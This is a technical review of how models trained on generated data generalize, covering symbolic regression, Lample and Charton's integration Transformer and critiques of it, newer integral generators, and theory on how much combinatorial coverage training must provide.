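In the experiments of Voigt and colleagues, a model sees 1,000 input-output pairs and has to write a program that computes the outputs from the inputs. The programs are formulas built from x, the four arithmetic operators, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. The formulas contain no numbers but can produce them, for instance 0 as x − x. Voigt and colleagues listed every valid formula with up to six operators, which gave about 7 million programs. A model's answer counts as correct if it produces the right outputs, even if it is written differently from the original program.

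To place a program in the *semantic* space, Voigt and colleagues compute its outputs on a fixed set of inputs, subtract their mean, divide by their standard deviation and compress the result to 32 numbers. This preserves the shape of the curve but not its scale, so x and x + x map to the same point. For the *syntactic* space, they count fragments of the program's tree, each containing a few neighbouring operators, and compress the counts to 32 numbers.

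The frequency experiment used three ways of drawing a million training programs. Semantic sampling favours programs with unusual curves by making each program's probability proportional to its average distance from its five nearest neighbours. Syntactic sampling does the same for unusual trees. Diverse sampling gives every distinct function the same chance, however many programs compute it. The table shows the percentage of test programs that each model solved in one attempt.

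| Training | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Semantic | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Syntactic | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

The model trained on the semantic sample lost about two thirds of its accuracy when the frequencies changed. The model trained on the diverse sample lost almost none, and it even beat the syntactic model on the syntactic test. The effect of a frequency shift on accuracy therefore depends heavily on the training distribution.

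Voigt and colleagues intended all three samples to have the same support, but their formula may not achieve this. If six or more programs compute the same function, each has five neighbours at distance zero in the semantic space, so the formula gives it a probability of zero. However, they repeated the experiment with only the shortest program for each function, which removes these duplicates. The semantic model still did far better on its own test (2.4%) than on the other two (0.4%).

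### Unfamiliar curves and unfamiliar trees

In the support experiment, Voigt and colleagues drew a ball around the centre of each space, just large enough to hold 80% of the programs. They trained a model on programs inside the ball and tested it on other programs from both inside and outside.

| Space | Inside, 1 attempt | Outside, 1 attempt | Inside, 10 attempts | Outside, 10 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
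| Semantic | 13.1 | 13.1 | 35.9 | 36.6 |
| Syntactic | 18.8 | 13.0 | 41.6 | 30.5 |

Accuracy did not fall on inputs outside the semantic support. It fell by about 30% on inputs outside the syntactic support, which is less than half of the semantic model's loss in the frequency experiment. Together with the SimpleLogic results, this is good evidence that a model can fail well inside the support and perform just as well some way outside it, so the edge of the support should not be treated as the point where models begin to fail.

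Voigt and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that a model can fit an unfamiliar curve with familiar structures but struggles to invent new ones. A simpler difference is that the model reads the curve and writes the tree, so the test with unfamiliar curves changes its input, while the test with new structures requires an unusual output. In a task where the model read a program and predicted its outputs, the contrast might be reversed.

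The ball is also a crude definition of support. A program just outside it can have training programs right next to it, while a region inside it counts as supported even if it contains almost no training programs. The programs outside also use the same operators as those inside. Voigt and colleagues don't report how a model trained on the whole space does on the outer programs. The ones with unusual trees may be harder for any model, in which case part of the drop has nothing to do with support, and the ones with unusual curves may be easier, which would hide a real effect of leaving them out of training.

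Accuracy was low throughout, so these comparisons cover the minority of programs that the models could solve. Only 20 to 26 answers per thousand broke the rules of the grammar, and many of the other wrong answers came close to the right curve.

Some of the successes probably depended on other programs in the training set that computed the same function. With one program per function, the best score fell from 30.5% to 2.4%, though the training set was also ten times smaller. In that version, the semantic model solved 0.1% of programs inside the ball and 0.2% outside. That is one or two programs in a test of a thousand, far too few to confirm that the support makes no difference. The syntactic drop was larger than before, at 56%, but it is also based on only a handful of programs.

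Larger models did better, but each doubling of computing power added only about the same number of percentage points. At every size, accuracy was about the same inside and outside the semantic ball, while the syntactic gap grew. Voigt and colleagues see this as a fundamental bottleneck of the architecture. That is a strong conclusion to draw from models that had at most eight layers, trained for no more than a day on a single graphics card, and produced no intermediate reasoning.

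At least when the test came from a different distribution, distance from the training data predicted whether a model would solve a program better than the boundary of the support did. The programs a model solved in these tests were on average closer to their nearest training program than those it failed on, which agrees with Bonnasse-Gahot's result for images. Voigt and colleagues conclude that the models blend memorized programs instead of composing new ones from first principles. But on the diverse model's own test set, solved and unsolved programs were equally close to the training data, and the model still failed on four out of five.

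## Symbolic integration tested across three generators

Integration is a good task for tracing how a generator's random choices lead to a model's failures, because a computer can usually check an integral by differentiating it. Lample and Charton trained their six-layer Transformer as a direct model on examples from three generators, and a model trained on one generator's examples often failed on another's.

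### One function through three generators

The forward generator draws a function such as x sin(x) as a question, and the algebra program SymPy integrates it to get the answer, sin(x) − x cos(x). The backward generator draws a function as an answer and differentiates it to get the question, so x sin(x) gives the question sin(x) + x cos(x).

The third generator uses integration by parts. It draws two functions F and G, differentiates them to get f and g, and applies the rule

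$$\int Fg = FG - \int fG.$$

If F is x and G is sin(x), their product is again x sin(x), and the integral on the right is that of sin(x). If the collection already includes that integral, −cos(x), the generator can add x cos(x) as a new question, with the answer x sin(x) + cos(x). It does this without using SymPy to integrate.

The model reads and writes expressions in prefix notation, which puts each operator before its arguments and so needs no brackets. In this notation x sin(x) takes four symbols, while its derivative and its integral take seven each. The forward example therefore has a short question and a long answer, and the backward example has the reverse. The full data sets show the same pattern, with lengths in symbols:

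| Generator | Training examples | Mean question | Mean answer | Longest question | Longest answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | 20 million | 18.9 | 49.6 | 69 | 508 |
| Backward | 40 million | 70.2 | 21.3 | 450 | 75 |
| By parts | 20 million | 17.5 | 26.4 | 226 | 206 |

In both the forward and the backward data, the function that the program draws averages about 20 symbols, and the one it computes is much longer. Differentiation lengthens most expressions because the product rule turns one product into two and the chain rule adds a factor for each nested function. Integrals are also often longer than the original functions, as with x³ sin(x). *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (Barket, England and Gerhard, 2023) notes that long random functions are especially likely to have no integral in terms of the usual functions. The forward questions that SymPy can integrate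 are therefore short.

### Training on one generator and testing on another

Lample and Charton used *beam search*, which builds several answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. A beam of 50 produces 50 different answers. Lample and Charton counted a question as solved if any of these was correct. The table shows the percentage of questions solved.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
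| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

When each model could give only one answer per problem, the forward-trained model solved 10.9% of the backward test and the backward-trained model solved 18.9% of the forward test. The backward-trained model failed to integrate functions as simple as x⁵ sin(x).

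Lample and Charton attribute the low scores to differences in expression length. A model trained on backward data learns that integration tends to shorten expressions, which is wrong for forward data, and a forward-trained model learns the opposite. The by-parts results fit this explanation, since by-parts questions are about as long as forward ones and the forward-trained model solves most of them. Lample and Charton conclude that the low scores come from the way they generated the data rather than from a failure to generalise, and that more varied data can raise them.

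However, a forward-trained model could also fail on many backward questions because they are longer than any in its training data. The average backward question has 70.2 symbols, and the longest question in the forward training data has 69. Lample and Charton don't report accuracy for questions of equal length, so their results can't separate the two causes. Barket and colleagues doubt that mixing the generators fixes the problem, because a model trained on all three may just have learned each one's patterns.

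One result suggests that the forward-trained model learned more than that. SymPy solves only 30% of the backward test, and the forward training data contains nothing that SymPy can't solve. Yet the forward-trained model found some integrals that SymPy could not, such as

$$\int \big(x^2(\tan^2 x + 1) + 2x\tan x + 1\big)\,dx = x^2\tan x + x.$$

The generator would have discarded these questions, so they were outside the training support. Lample and Charton give examples of the model's successes but don't say how many there were, and overall the model solved fewer backward questions than SymPy did. But the successes show that the model's limits did not exactly match SymPy's.

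### The comparison with Mathematica

A comparison with commercial algebra programs on 500 backward questions drew the most attention. The model trained on such questions solved 98.4% when allowed one answer and 99.6% when allowed ten. Mathematica solved 84.0% within 30 seconds, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%.

Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called this an impressive accomplishment "as far as it goes" but objected that the model handles only a limited subset of the problems that Mathematica does. The test also favoured the model. Every question was the derivative of a fairly short function, and the model had trained on 40 million questions of just this kind. One question that defeated Mathematica contained the square root of

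$$-16x^8 + 112x^7 - 204x^6 + 28x^5 - x^4 + 1.$$

When Lample and Charton rewrote this polynomial as 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)², Mathematica found the integral. The generator had started from the function in the brackets, and expanding the square had hidden it.

Other questions would favour the algebra programs. Barket, England and Gerhard (2024), in *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions*, repeat an example of Davis's:

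$$\int \sin^2\!\big(e^{e^x}\big) + \cos^2\!\big(e^{e^x}\big)\,dx = x.$$

Almost any algebra program would simplify the function to 1. Barket and colleagues expect the model to do poorly on it because the model's generators are extremely unlikely to produce such a question. Even if one did, the cleaning step that replaces sin² + cos² with 1 would probably remove it.

*A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) criticizes the scoring for counting timeouts and wrong answers together, although only the Transformer should produce wrong answers. The distinction matters to anyone who relies on the output, but it hardly changes the percentages and is a less serious problem than the choice of test questions. Lample and Charton's appendix reports that Mathematica ran out of time on 3.2% of the questions at the 30-second limit. With three minutes, it solved 84.6%, and solving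 every question still unfinished would have raised that to only 86.2%.

### Small changes to familiar questions

Davis made his case without running the model. Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, tested the version trained on all three generators. Their measure, Fail@k, is the share of N questions on which all of the model's k best answers are wrong:

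$$\text{Fail@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_k(x_i),$$

where $m_k(x_i)$ is 0 if the derivative of at least one of the k answers equals the question $x_i$, and 1 otherwise. The answers come from beam search, so they are all different. In most of the tests, Welleck and colleagues counted an answer as correct if SymPy took too long to check it, which makes the failure rates too low if anything. On the other hand, SymPy sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal, so it can reject a correct answer.

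The first tests used simple functions with coefficients k₁ and k₂ drawn at random from numbers up to 100. The table shows the percentage of failures.

| Question | Fail@1 | Fail@10 | Fail@50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k₁x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k₁ ln(k₂x) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k₁x⁴² | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0 |
| k₁ exp(k₂x) | 30.3 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| k₁ sin(k₂x) | 29.7 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| k₁ cos(k₂x) | 28.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
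| k₁ tan(k₂x) | 24.2 | 17.4 | 13.9 |

The model only has to divide by 2 to integrate k₁x, and it can integrate the logarithm by copying the coefficients into a fixed pattern, k₁x(ln(k₂x) − 1). The other functions require it to divide by a less familiar number. It correctly integrated 30cos(39x) as (10/13) sin(39x), but for 17cos(83x) it wrote (1/17) sin(83x) instead of (17/83) sin(83x). It got 26x⁴² right and 88x⁴² wrong, although both require division by 43.

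The model also failed on altered versions of validation questions it had solved. Its first answer was wrong 16.3% of the time when the integrand was multiplied by a whole number up to 100, but only 3.3% of the time when eˣ was added. Unfamiliar coefficients therefore seem to cause more trouble than an extra familiar term.

### Where the large numbers come from

17cos(83x) lies within the training support, even though the forward sampler draws no number above 5. The sampler can build 83 as 4·4·5 + 3 and 17 as 4·4 + 1, using eight operators for the whole expression, and the cleaning step then evaluates the arithmetic. 30cos(39x) also takes eight operators. With all 15 permitted operators, the sampler can multiply sixteen fives to make about 150 billion.

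Differentiation and integration create further numbers, as when x⁵ becomes 5x⁴. Large exponents can arise even though the sampler has no operator for powers, because exp(209 · log(x)) simplifies to x²⁰⁹.

In a sample of 200,000 training sequences, Welleck and colleagues found that 99.4% of the positive whole numbers were below 100, 0.2% were between 100 and 200, and 0.096% were between 1,000 and 2,000. The coefficients in the table above therefore come from a range that was common in training. But two coefficients up to 100 allow 10,000 pairs per function, and training probably included few of them. A model that had learned to divide would not need to have seen each pair, so these failures are good evidence that the model had learned division only for some numbers.

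### Sums and longer expressions

The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a model that can integrate two functions should be able to integrate their sum. Welleck and colleagues tested this by adding together randomly chosen functions that the model had integrated correctly. If the model always applied the sum rule, every failure rate in this table would be zero.

| Functions added | Terms | Fail@1 | Fail@10 | Fail@50 |
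| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple functions with coefficients | 2 | 29.2 | 16.2 | 8.6 |
| Simple functions with coefficients | 4 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 23.1 |
| Powers of x, with exponents up to 1,000 or their reciprocals | 2 | 84.9 | 72.4 | 70.8 |
| Powers of x, with exponents up to 1,000 or their reciprocals | 4 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 86.2 |
| Validation questions of up to 20 symbols | 2 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
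| Validation questions of up to 20 symbols | 4 | 79.2 | 69.0 | 52.5 |

The model could integrate x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately, for example, but its best answer for x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ was x²⁰⁵/205, which omits one term and gets the other wrong.

The model's first answer was right for 85% of the pairs of validation questions, so it evidently learned something about sums. How well it applied the sum rule depended on the terms being added. It did worst on powers, whose exponents were often numbers that are rare in the training data.

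Length may also explain part of the failure rate on sums of four validation questions. Welleck and colleagues limited each question to 20 symbols so that the sums would be no longer than the training questions. But long questions with long answers are still unusual in the training data. No forward question has more than 69 symbols, and no backward answer has more than 75. Only the by-parts generator could have produced a pair that exceeds both limits, and most of its examples are short. Some of the four-term sums probably exceed both.

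Welleck and colleagues then raised the generator's limit on operators. The failure rate for the first answer was 1.6% for expressions with up to 15 operators, 10.7% with 20, 37.1% with 30 and 59.2% with 35, so accuracy fell gradually beyond the training limit. With larger coefficients, the model still did well on k₁x and k₁ ln(k₂x), but its failure rate on other functions rose to nearly 100%.

### SAGGA

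Welleck and colleagues found further failures with SAGGA, their genetic search. It starts from a few simple questions, such as x + 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Change each question at random, for instance by replacing a number, swapping an operation or adding a term. This makes about 1,000 new questions.
2. Give each new question a fitness score. The usual score is 0 if the model's first answer is correct, and otherwise 1 divided by the question's length, which favours short failures.
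3. Save the questions that score above a threshold in an archive.
4. Sort the candidates into ten groups of similar questions and take the fittest from each group as the starting points for the next round.

The grouping keeps the search from producing many versions of the same failure. SAGGA stops when the archive holds 1,000 questions, which usually took three or four rounds of about four minutes each.

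A researcher can look for particular kinds of failure by changing the score SAGGA uses or the edits it may make. When Welleck and colleagues let it change only the numbers, the search showed that the model could integrate the constant −103 but not −104. For −104 the model wrote x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625 rather than the correct −104x.

When every kind of change was allowed, the search also found questions that the model could never have answered. The integral of sin(4x)/x requires a special function that is missing from the model's vocabulary, and the integral of xˣ has no known formula. SAGGA counts these as failures too. These failures confirm Davis's point about the limited range of problems, but they aren't evidence that the model combines familiar parts badly.

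### Errors of search and errors of the model

Beam search doesn't examine every possible answer, so a wrong output can have two causes. In a *search error*, the model gives a correct answer a higher probability than the returned answer, but the search misses it. In a *model error*, the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than any correct one, so a better search would not help.

To distinguish search errors from model errors, Welleck and colleagues widened the beam to 500 for the simple functions, and found that the failures were model errors made with high confidence. When none of the 500 answers was correct, the first had an average probability of 0.94, and all 500 together accounted for 99.4%. Any correct answers the search missed therefore shared less than 1% of the probability. When the list included a correct answer, it was often near the bottom, where probabilities were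 around 0.0000035.

Welleck and colleagues also compared the probabilities the model assigned to its wrong answers and to the reference answers on the forward validation set. When its first answer was wrong, the reference answer was less probable in 91.6% of cases. When all ten answers were wrong, the reference answer was less probable than the last of them in 65.2% of cases. A correct answer written in another form might have been more probable, so these percentages could somewhat overstate the share of model errors.

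Such a model can still be useful if it produces many answers to each question. For k₁ exp(k₂x), the failure rate dropped from about 30% with one answer to 3% with 500. This improvement depends partly on SymPy, which picks out the correct answer, as do Lample and Charton's accuracies with a beam of 50. Checking answers for 3,000 sums of powers took about 5 minutes with one answer per question and over 2 hours with 50.

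These failure rates all come from a small 2019 model and are now mainly of historical interest. In *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*, Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues (2021) changed the model to take more account of mathematical structure, such as the order of operations. They reported 98.80% correct answers, and 99.79% after combining several models. But Lample and Charton's models were already close to 100% on their own generators, so gains of this size don't show whether a model can answer another generator's questions.

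### Generators built on integration theory

Barket and colleagues worked on the data instead. In their 2023 paper they list two faults in the original generators. The first is a mismatch in length between questions and answers. The two lengths differed by fewer than 10 symbols in only 29% of forward pairs, 9% of backward pairs and 65% of by-parts pairs. The second is repetition. After Piotrowski and colleagues replaced the coefficients in the data with a single symbol, only 35% of the forward examples, 75% of the backward examples and 24% of the by-parts examples were still unique. Many test questions were therefore copies of training questions with different numbers, which makes near-perfect accuracy on them less impressive.

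Their remedy uses a theorem of Liouville's. If a function f has an integral in terms of the usual functions, the integral has the form

$$\int f = v_0 + \sum_i c_i \log(v_i),$$

where the $c_i$ are constants and the $v_i$ contain only the kinds of function that already appear in f. The Risch algorithm, a standard method of integration, uses this form to decide whether an integral exists and to find it.

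The *Risch generator* chooses the denominator of a fraction, leaves the numerator unknown, and works out which numerators make the fraction integrable. For example, if the denominator is log(x) + 1 and the numerator is a fraction of polynomials in x, the numerator has to be C/x for some constant C. The integral is then C log(log(x) + 1). In a sample of 10,000 examples, the integrand and integral were close in length in 86% of the pairs, and 97% of the pairs were unique after the coefficients were replaced. But the generator can't handle roots, and it covers only some kinds of nested function.

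The *Liouville generator* of 2024 is simpler. It makes up an answer in Liouville's form and differentiates it. This is backward generation with a more carefully chosen answer, and the choice fills a gap. Suppose the ordinary backward generator draws 1/log(x) + 1/log²(x). The derivative is

$$-\frac{1}{x\log^2(x)} - \frac{2}{x\log^3(x)},$$

which has no term with a single log(x) in the denominator. To get one, the answer must also contain log(log(x)), whose derivative is 1/(x log(x)). A random sampler will rarely add exactly the right logarithm. The Liouville generator adds such logarithms deliberately, using factors of the denominator it has already chosen.

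In 100,000 of the generator's examples, Barket and colleagues found no two that differed only in their coefficients. The questions still tend to be longer than the answers, though by much less than in backward data. Barket and colleagues admit that the generator is very unlikely to produce Davis's example and that perhaps no single generator can cover every case.

### A few examples from the other direction

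For some problems, a forward generator can produce only a narrow range of examples. One such problem is finding a *Lyapunov function*, which proves that a system is stable. If the state z of the system changes at the rate h(z), a Lyapunov function V is positive everywhere except at the resting point and never increases as the system moves:

$$\nabla V(z)\cdot h(z) \le 0.$$

For instance, V = x² + y² shows that the system x′ = y − x, y′ = −x − y is stable, because V changes at the rate 2x(y − x) + 2y(−x − y) = −2x² − 2y². Mathematicians can systematically find these functions only in a few special cases, so a forward generator is limited to those cases. A backward generator can build a stable system from a random V.

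In *Global Lyapunov functions* (2024), Alfarano, Charton and Hayat trained Transformers on this task and found that adding a few forward examples to the backward data improved the transfer to forward problems. So few examples probably didn't teach the model much mathematics, but corrected what it had learned about what questions and answers are typically like. For integration, Lample and Charton added all 20 million forward examples at once and report no result for a smaller number, so far fewer may have been enough.

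### Problems from real users

Barket and colleagues argue that even 99% accuracy is too low to replace an exact algorithm, so they have since given the model an easier task. In *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (Barket, England and Gerhard, 2025), the model predicts which of Maple's 13 integration methods will give the simplest answer, and Maple then computes the integral. A bad prediction may lead to a clumsy answer or a wasted attempt.

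The training set contained a million examples, divided equally among six generators: Lample and Charton's three, the Risch and Liouville generators, and one based on the substitution rule. The model's input omits most numbers. A symbol for "two-digit number" replaces each coefficient in 17cos(83x), so the input is the same as for 30cos(39x). This is reasonable for choosing a method, which rarely depends on the exact coefficients, but the model couldn't write the answer without them.

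The best model, a Transformer that takes each expression as a tree, chose an optimal method for nearly 90% of 70,000 new examples from the generators. Barket and colleagues also tested it on 13,040 problems from Maple's test suite, which includes user queries and bug reports, and it chose an optimal method for 73% of them. Its choice gave an answer within 10% of the smallest possible size on 80% of these problems, 17.3 percentage points more than Maple's fixed order of methods.

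Using six generators thus did not close the gap between generated and real problems. Some of the progress also came from changing what the models predict. Earlier models predicted separately for each method whether it would be the best. On Maple's problems, they barely improved on the fixed order, even with the same training data. The newer models first predict which methods will work at all and then rank those, so they also learn from the second- and third-best choices.

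## How much of the combination space training must cover

A generator with M components and chains of K steps has M^K ordered combinations. With 16 components, that makes 4,096 chains of three and about a million chains of five. Only 16 chains are needed to show every component once in every position, for instance if each chain repeats a single component. This minimum is M^(1−K) of all combinations, or 0.4% for chains of three and 0.0015% for chains of five. As chains get longer, a model that needs a fixed percentage of the combinations will soon run out of data, unlike one that needs only the components. Theorists have worked out when the minimum can be enough, and experiments show how much more networks need in practice.

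### What the theorems require

For some generators, covering every component is nearly enough. Wiedemer and colleagues write a picture of several figures as

$$f(z) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1),\dots,\varphi_K(z_K)\big),$$

where φₖ draws figure k from its description zₖ and C lays the drawings over one another. They prove that a model that matches f everywhere on the training support also matches it on every new combination, under certain assumptions. The model must use the same C, the functions must be smooth, and the model's separate drawings must be right for at least one training picture. Training must also have compositional support, so that every value of every component occurs, and *sufficient support*.

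The second kind of support matters because figures can hide each other. If C simply added the drawings pixel by pixel, changing one description would change the picture only through that figure, and the training pictures would reveal how each drawing depends on its description. But a hidden pixel doesn't respond to anything. Sufficient support therefore requires that, for each description zₖ, training includes a finite set P′ of points that share it and satisfy

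$$\mathrm{rank}\sum_{p\in P'}\frac{\partial C}{\partial \varphi_k}\big(\varphi(p)\big) = m,$$

where m is the number of values in the drawing of figure k. In plain words, the other figures have to move around enough for every pixel of figure k to show at least once.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this with pictures of two figures. One network drew the whole picture at once, while a two-part network drew each figure separately and overlaid the drawings with a fixed formula. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect pictures, 0 for always drawing the average picture, and negative for anything worse.

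| Training pictures | Network | R² on similar pictures | R² on all combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random combinations | Single | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| One figure always in a base form | Single | 0.95 | −0.50 |
| One figure always in a base form | Two-part | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Figures with roughly similar descriptions | Two-part | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Figures with very similar descriptions | Two-part | 0.87 | 0.59 |
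| Some positions of a figure missing | Two-part | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Very similar figures overlap so heavily that parts of the one behind are never visible, and accuracy falls, which is consistent with the theorem. But the conditions are stricter than necessary. A version that also gave each pixel a transparency value still reached 0.98 on all combinations, even though no training set can satisfy sufficient support for it.

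The two-part network had the combining rule built in, so its success doesn't show that a network can learn one. The theorem also assumes a perfect fit to the training distribution, so it doesn't cover a model with small errors there. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) compares modular and fully connected networks on functions of two inputs. It attributes the modular network's success on new combinations to its separate branches, which learned the two component functions up to a shift and a scale factor.

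Training can include every component and still leave it unclear how some of them combine. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) show this in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* with a *hypernetwork*, a network that generates the weights of another network. Each task mixes K of M weight matrices, or modules:

$$y = a^\top \psi(Wx), \qquad W = \sum_m z^{(m)}\,\Theta^{(m)}.$$

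Here ψ is an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A student network of the same form has to recover the modules from examples of each training task. The paper's example has six modules, each task mixes two, and the new task mixes modules 1 and 6. In the table, a dash links two modules that occur together in training.

| Training pairs | Graph of modules | Support |
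| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 5 and 6 | 1–2–3 and 4–5–6 | disconnected |
| the same four, plus 3 and 4 | 1–2–3–4–5–6 | connected |

The student can solve every task in the first training set and still fail on the new task. Suppose that, for some input, module 1 sends 2 and −1 to two hidden units and module 6 sends 1 and −3. The totals are 3 and −4, so if the network applies ReLU and adds the results, the correct answer is 3. But the student may have learned the two units in the opposite order for modules 4, 5 and 6, which doesn't affect any task within that group. When it mixes modules 1 and 6, it then adds 2 to −3 and −1 to 1. The totals become −1 and 0, and its answer is 0. Training on modules 3 and 4 together rules out this mismatch.

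Support is *connected* if the training combinations link all the modules in this way. Five of the 15 possible pairs are enough here, and in general the number of training tasks only needs to grow in proportion to M. Schug and colleagues prove this for a student with exactly as many modules and hidden units as the network it imitates. A student with more modules than training tasks could use a separate module for each task and learn nothing about their shared structure. The student also fits its mixing weights to examples of each new task, which is easier than following an instruction it has never seen.

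### Every operation at every step

If a model finishes one step before it starts the next, it doesn't have to match up hidden units in this way. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, work out how many random combinations are enough for such tasks. Let a task have T steps with D possible operations at each. As with combinations that a sampler never draws, n random tasks all miss a given operation at a given step with probability of at most e^(−n/D). There are DT pairs of an operation and a step. The chance that training misses any of them is therefore at most

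$$DT\,e^{-n/D},$$

which is 1% when n = D ln(100DT). Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that a suitable learner can then identify an unseen task from a modest number of solved examples with at least 98% probability, given unlimited data on each training task.

The proof doesn't guarantee that a Transformer is such a learner, so one was trained on parity tasks. Each task is to determine whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones at a particular set of secret positions. The prompt contains solved examples that show the running result after each secret position, and the model has to infer the positions from them. With 15 bits and 7 secret positions, there are 6,435 tasks, and training on 122 of them gave over 95% accuracy on the rest. About the same number of training tasks was enough with 3 secret positions, where there are only 455 tasks.

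Models trained without the running results did little better than chance on a version with 45 tasks, no matter how many of those tasks they trained on. In the theorem's terms, these models face a single step with a separate operation for each task, so they have no components to recombine and training would have to include nearly every task.

The choice of training tasks also matters. Abedsoltan and colleagues next used 10 bits and 3 secret positions, which makes 120 tasks. When they removed every task with both position 4 and position 6 from training, the model got 96.2% right on the removed tasks. When they instead removed every task whose second secret position was 5, it got 45.6%, no better than guessing. If the positions are always in ascending order, as in their examples, the second removal excluded only 20 tasks, and position 5 still came first or last in 16 of the training tasks. The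 model had learned to use position 5 at some steps but not at every step, which is the sort of gap that D_pos measures.

The same ordering makes the 95% figure less impressive. With 15 bits and 7 secret positions, only one task starts with position 9, and a sample of 122 tasks will almost certainly miss it. The model might well fail on that task, but that failure would barely lower an average over random test tasks.

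Abedsoltan and colleagues also trained models on sequences of 25 additions and multiplications. A few hundred training sequences were enough for the 33 million possible ones. This is many times the 17 that D ln(100DT) gives for two operations (D = 2) and 25 steps (T = 25). For chains of translations between languages, the number of training chains needed grew linearly with chain length rather than logarithmically. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate from one step to the next.

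Ramesh and colleagues found much the same for models that compose letter substitutions step by step. The table shows average accuracy over the 3,125 chains in their main experiment, where each of the five positions has its own four functions plus the identity. Guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Training chains | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 21 chains with at most one function besides the identity | 14 |
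| The same 21, plus 5 random chains | 76 |
| The same 21, plus 10 random chains | 93 |
| 25 random chains | 75 |
| 50 random chains | 98 |
| 100 random chains | 100 |

The formula D ln(100DT) gives 39 for this task, which falls between the 25 chains that were too few and the 50 that were nearly enough. The first row shows that the model learned almost nothing about chains from seeing each function on its own, in its proper position. Adding only ten chains of several functions fixed most of this.

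But the model trained on 100 chains had learned each function only for its own position. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 11% when one function in a test chain came from another position's set. Ramesh and colleagues then trained a model on the 21 simple chains, 10 ordinary random ones and 100 with functions in unusual positions. This model handled some of the four million free arrangements. Its accuracy was 74% on chains with all five functions in their usual positions and 48% when all five were displaced.

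Architecture makes a difference too. LSTMs failed on this task, while Transformers of several sizes succeeded.

### Swapping equivalent fragments

The account in *The Coverage Principle* is less encouraging. Its main task has three input symbols and the answer

$$t = f_2\big(f_1(x_1,x_2),\,x_3\big),$$

where f₁ and f₂ are random tables and the model sees only the final answer. Suppose f₁ gives the same result for AB as for CD. The two fragments are then interchangeable in front of any third symbol. A learner can notice this if ABE and CDE have the same answer in training, and if it has also seen ABF, it can infer the answer to CDF. All the inputs within reach of such swaps make up the *coverage* of the training set. A cautious learner might want to see two fragments agree in k different contexts before it treats them as equivalent, which makes the coverage smaller.

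The experiments used 50 symbols and an 8-layer Transformer, and only 70% of each table's entries occurred in training. On inputs that needed a missing entry, accuracy stayed at chance (1 in 50). This is weak evidence about composition, because no learner can guess an unseen entry of a random table. The other inputs are more informative, and with 5,000 training examples all of them were within coverage for k = 1. But even with 10,000 examples, inputs whose fragments shared few contexts took far longer to learn than those whose fragments shared many.

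A rough calculation shows how much data such a learner needs. With n symbols there are n³ inputs, and a training set of N examples contains a share p = N/n³ of them. Two fragments both occur with a given third symbol with probability p², so the chance that they share k contexts is roughly (np²)^k when np² is small. Each fragment has about n others with the same intermediate result. To link it to at least one of them, n(np²)^k must be about 1 or more, which gives

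$$N \gtrsim n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}.$$

The required data grows at least as fast as the square of the number of symbols, and faster if the learner needs more evidence. The measured exponent was 2.26 for the two-step task and 2.58 for a three-step task. Models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters had almost the same exponents.

Coverage shrinks sharply if a symbol affects the answer in two ways. When x₂ also enters the second step directly, fragments can replace each other only if they have the same x₂. AB and CD are no longer interchangeable, because B and D may affect the second step differently. Under the standard training schedule, the Transformer failed to master this task even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples. It reached 96% only after 36,000 passes through the data.

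Random tables also lack some of the regularities that help a learner in other tasks. In arithmetic, for example, a model that has learned that a + b equals b + a can answer questions that its training data didn't cover. A model might also reuse one operation at several steps if its architecture encourages this.

### Larger models and more combinations

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, test whether ordinary networks can generalize to new combinations without built-in modules. Their main tasks have the same form as those of Schug and colleagues, where each task is a weighted sum of at most K of M weight matrices, with weights between 0.5 and 1. Order doesn't matter, so 16 matrices in groups of three give 560 sets instead of 4,096. A fully connected network receives the input and a description of the task. The researchers count it as successful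 if its R² on held-out tasks exceeds 0.95.

The number of training tasks needed for success grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Given enough training tasks, wider and deeper networks did better on the held-out ones, even though they also had more capacity to memorise. The results were similar in a grid world where the network had to learn the best actions for combinations of preferences. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a fully connected network can approximate all the tasks of the first kind with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to M, whereas memorising every combination would take exponentially many neurons. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that training will find the smaller solution.

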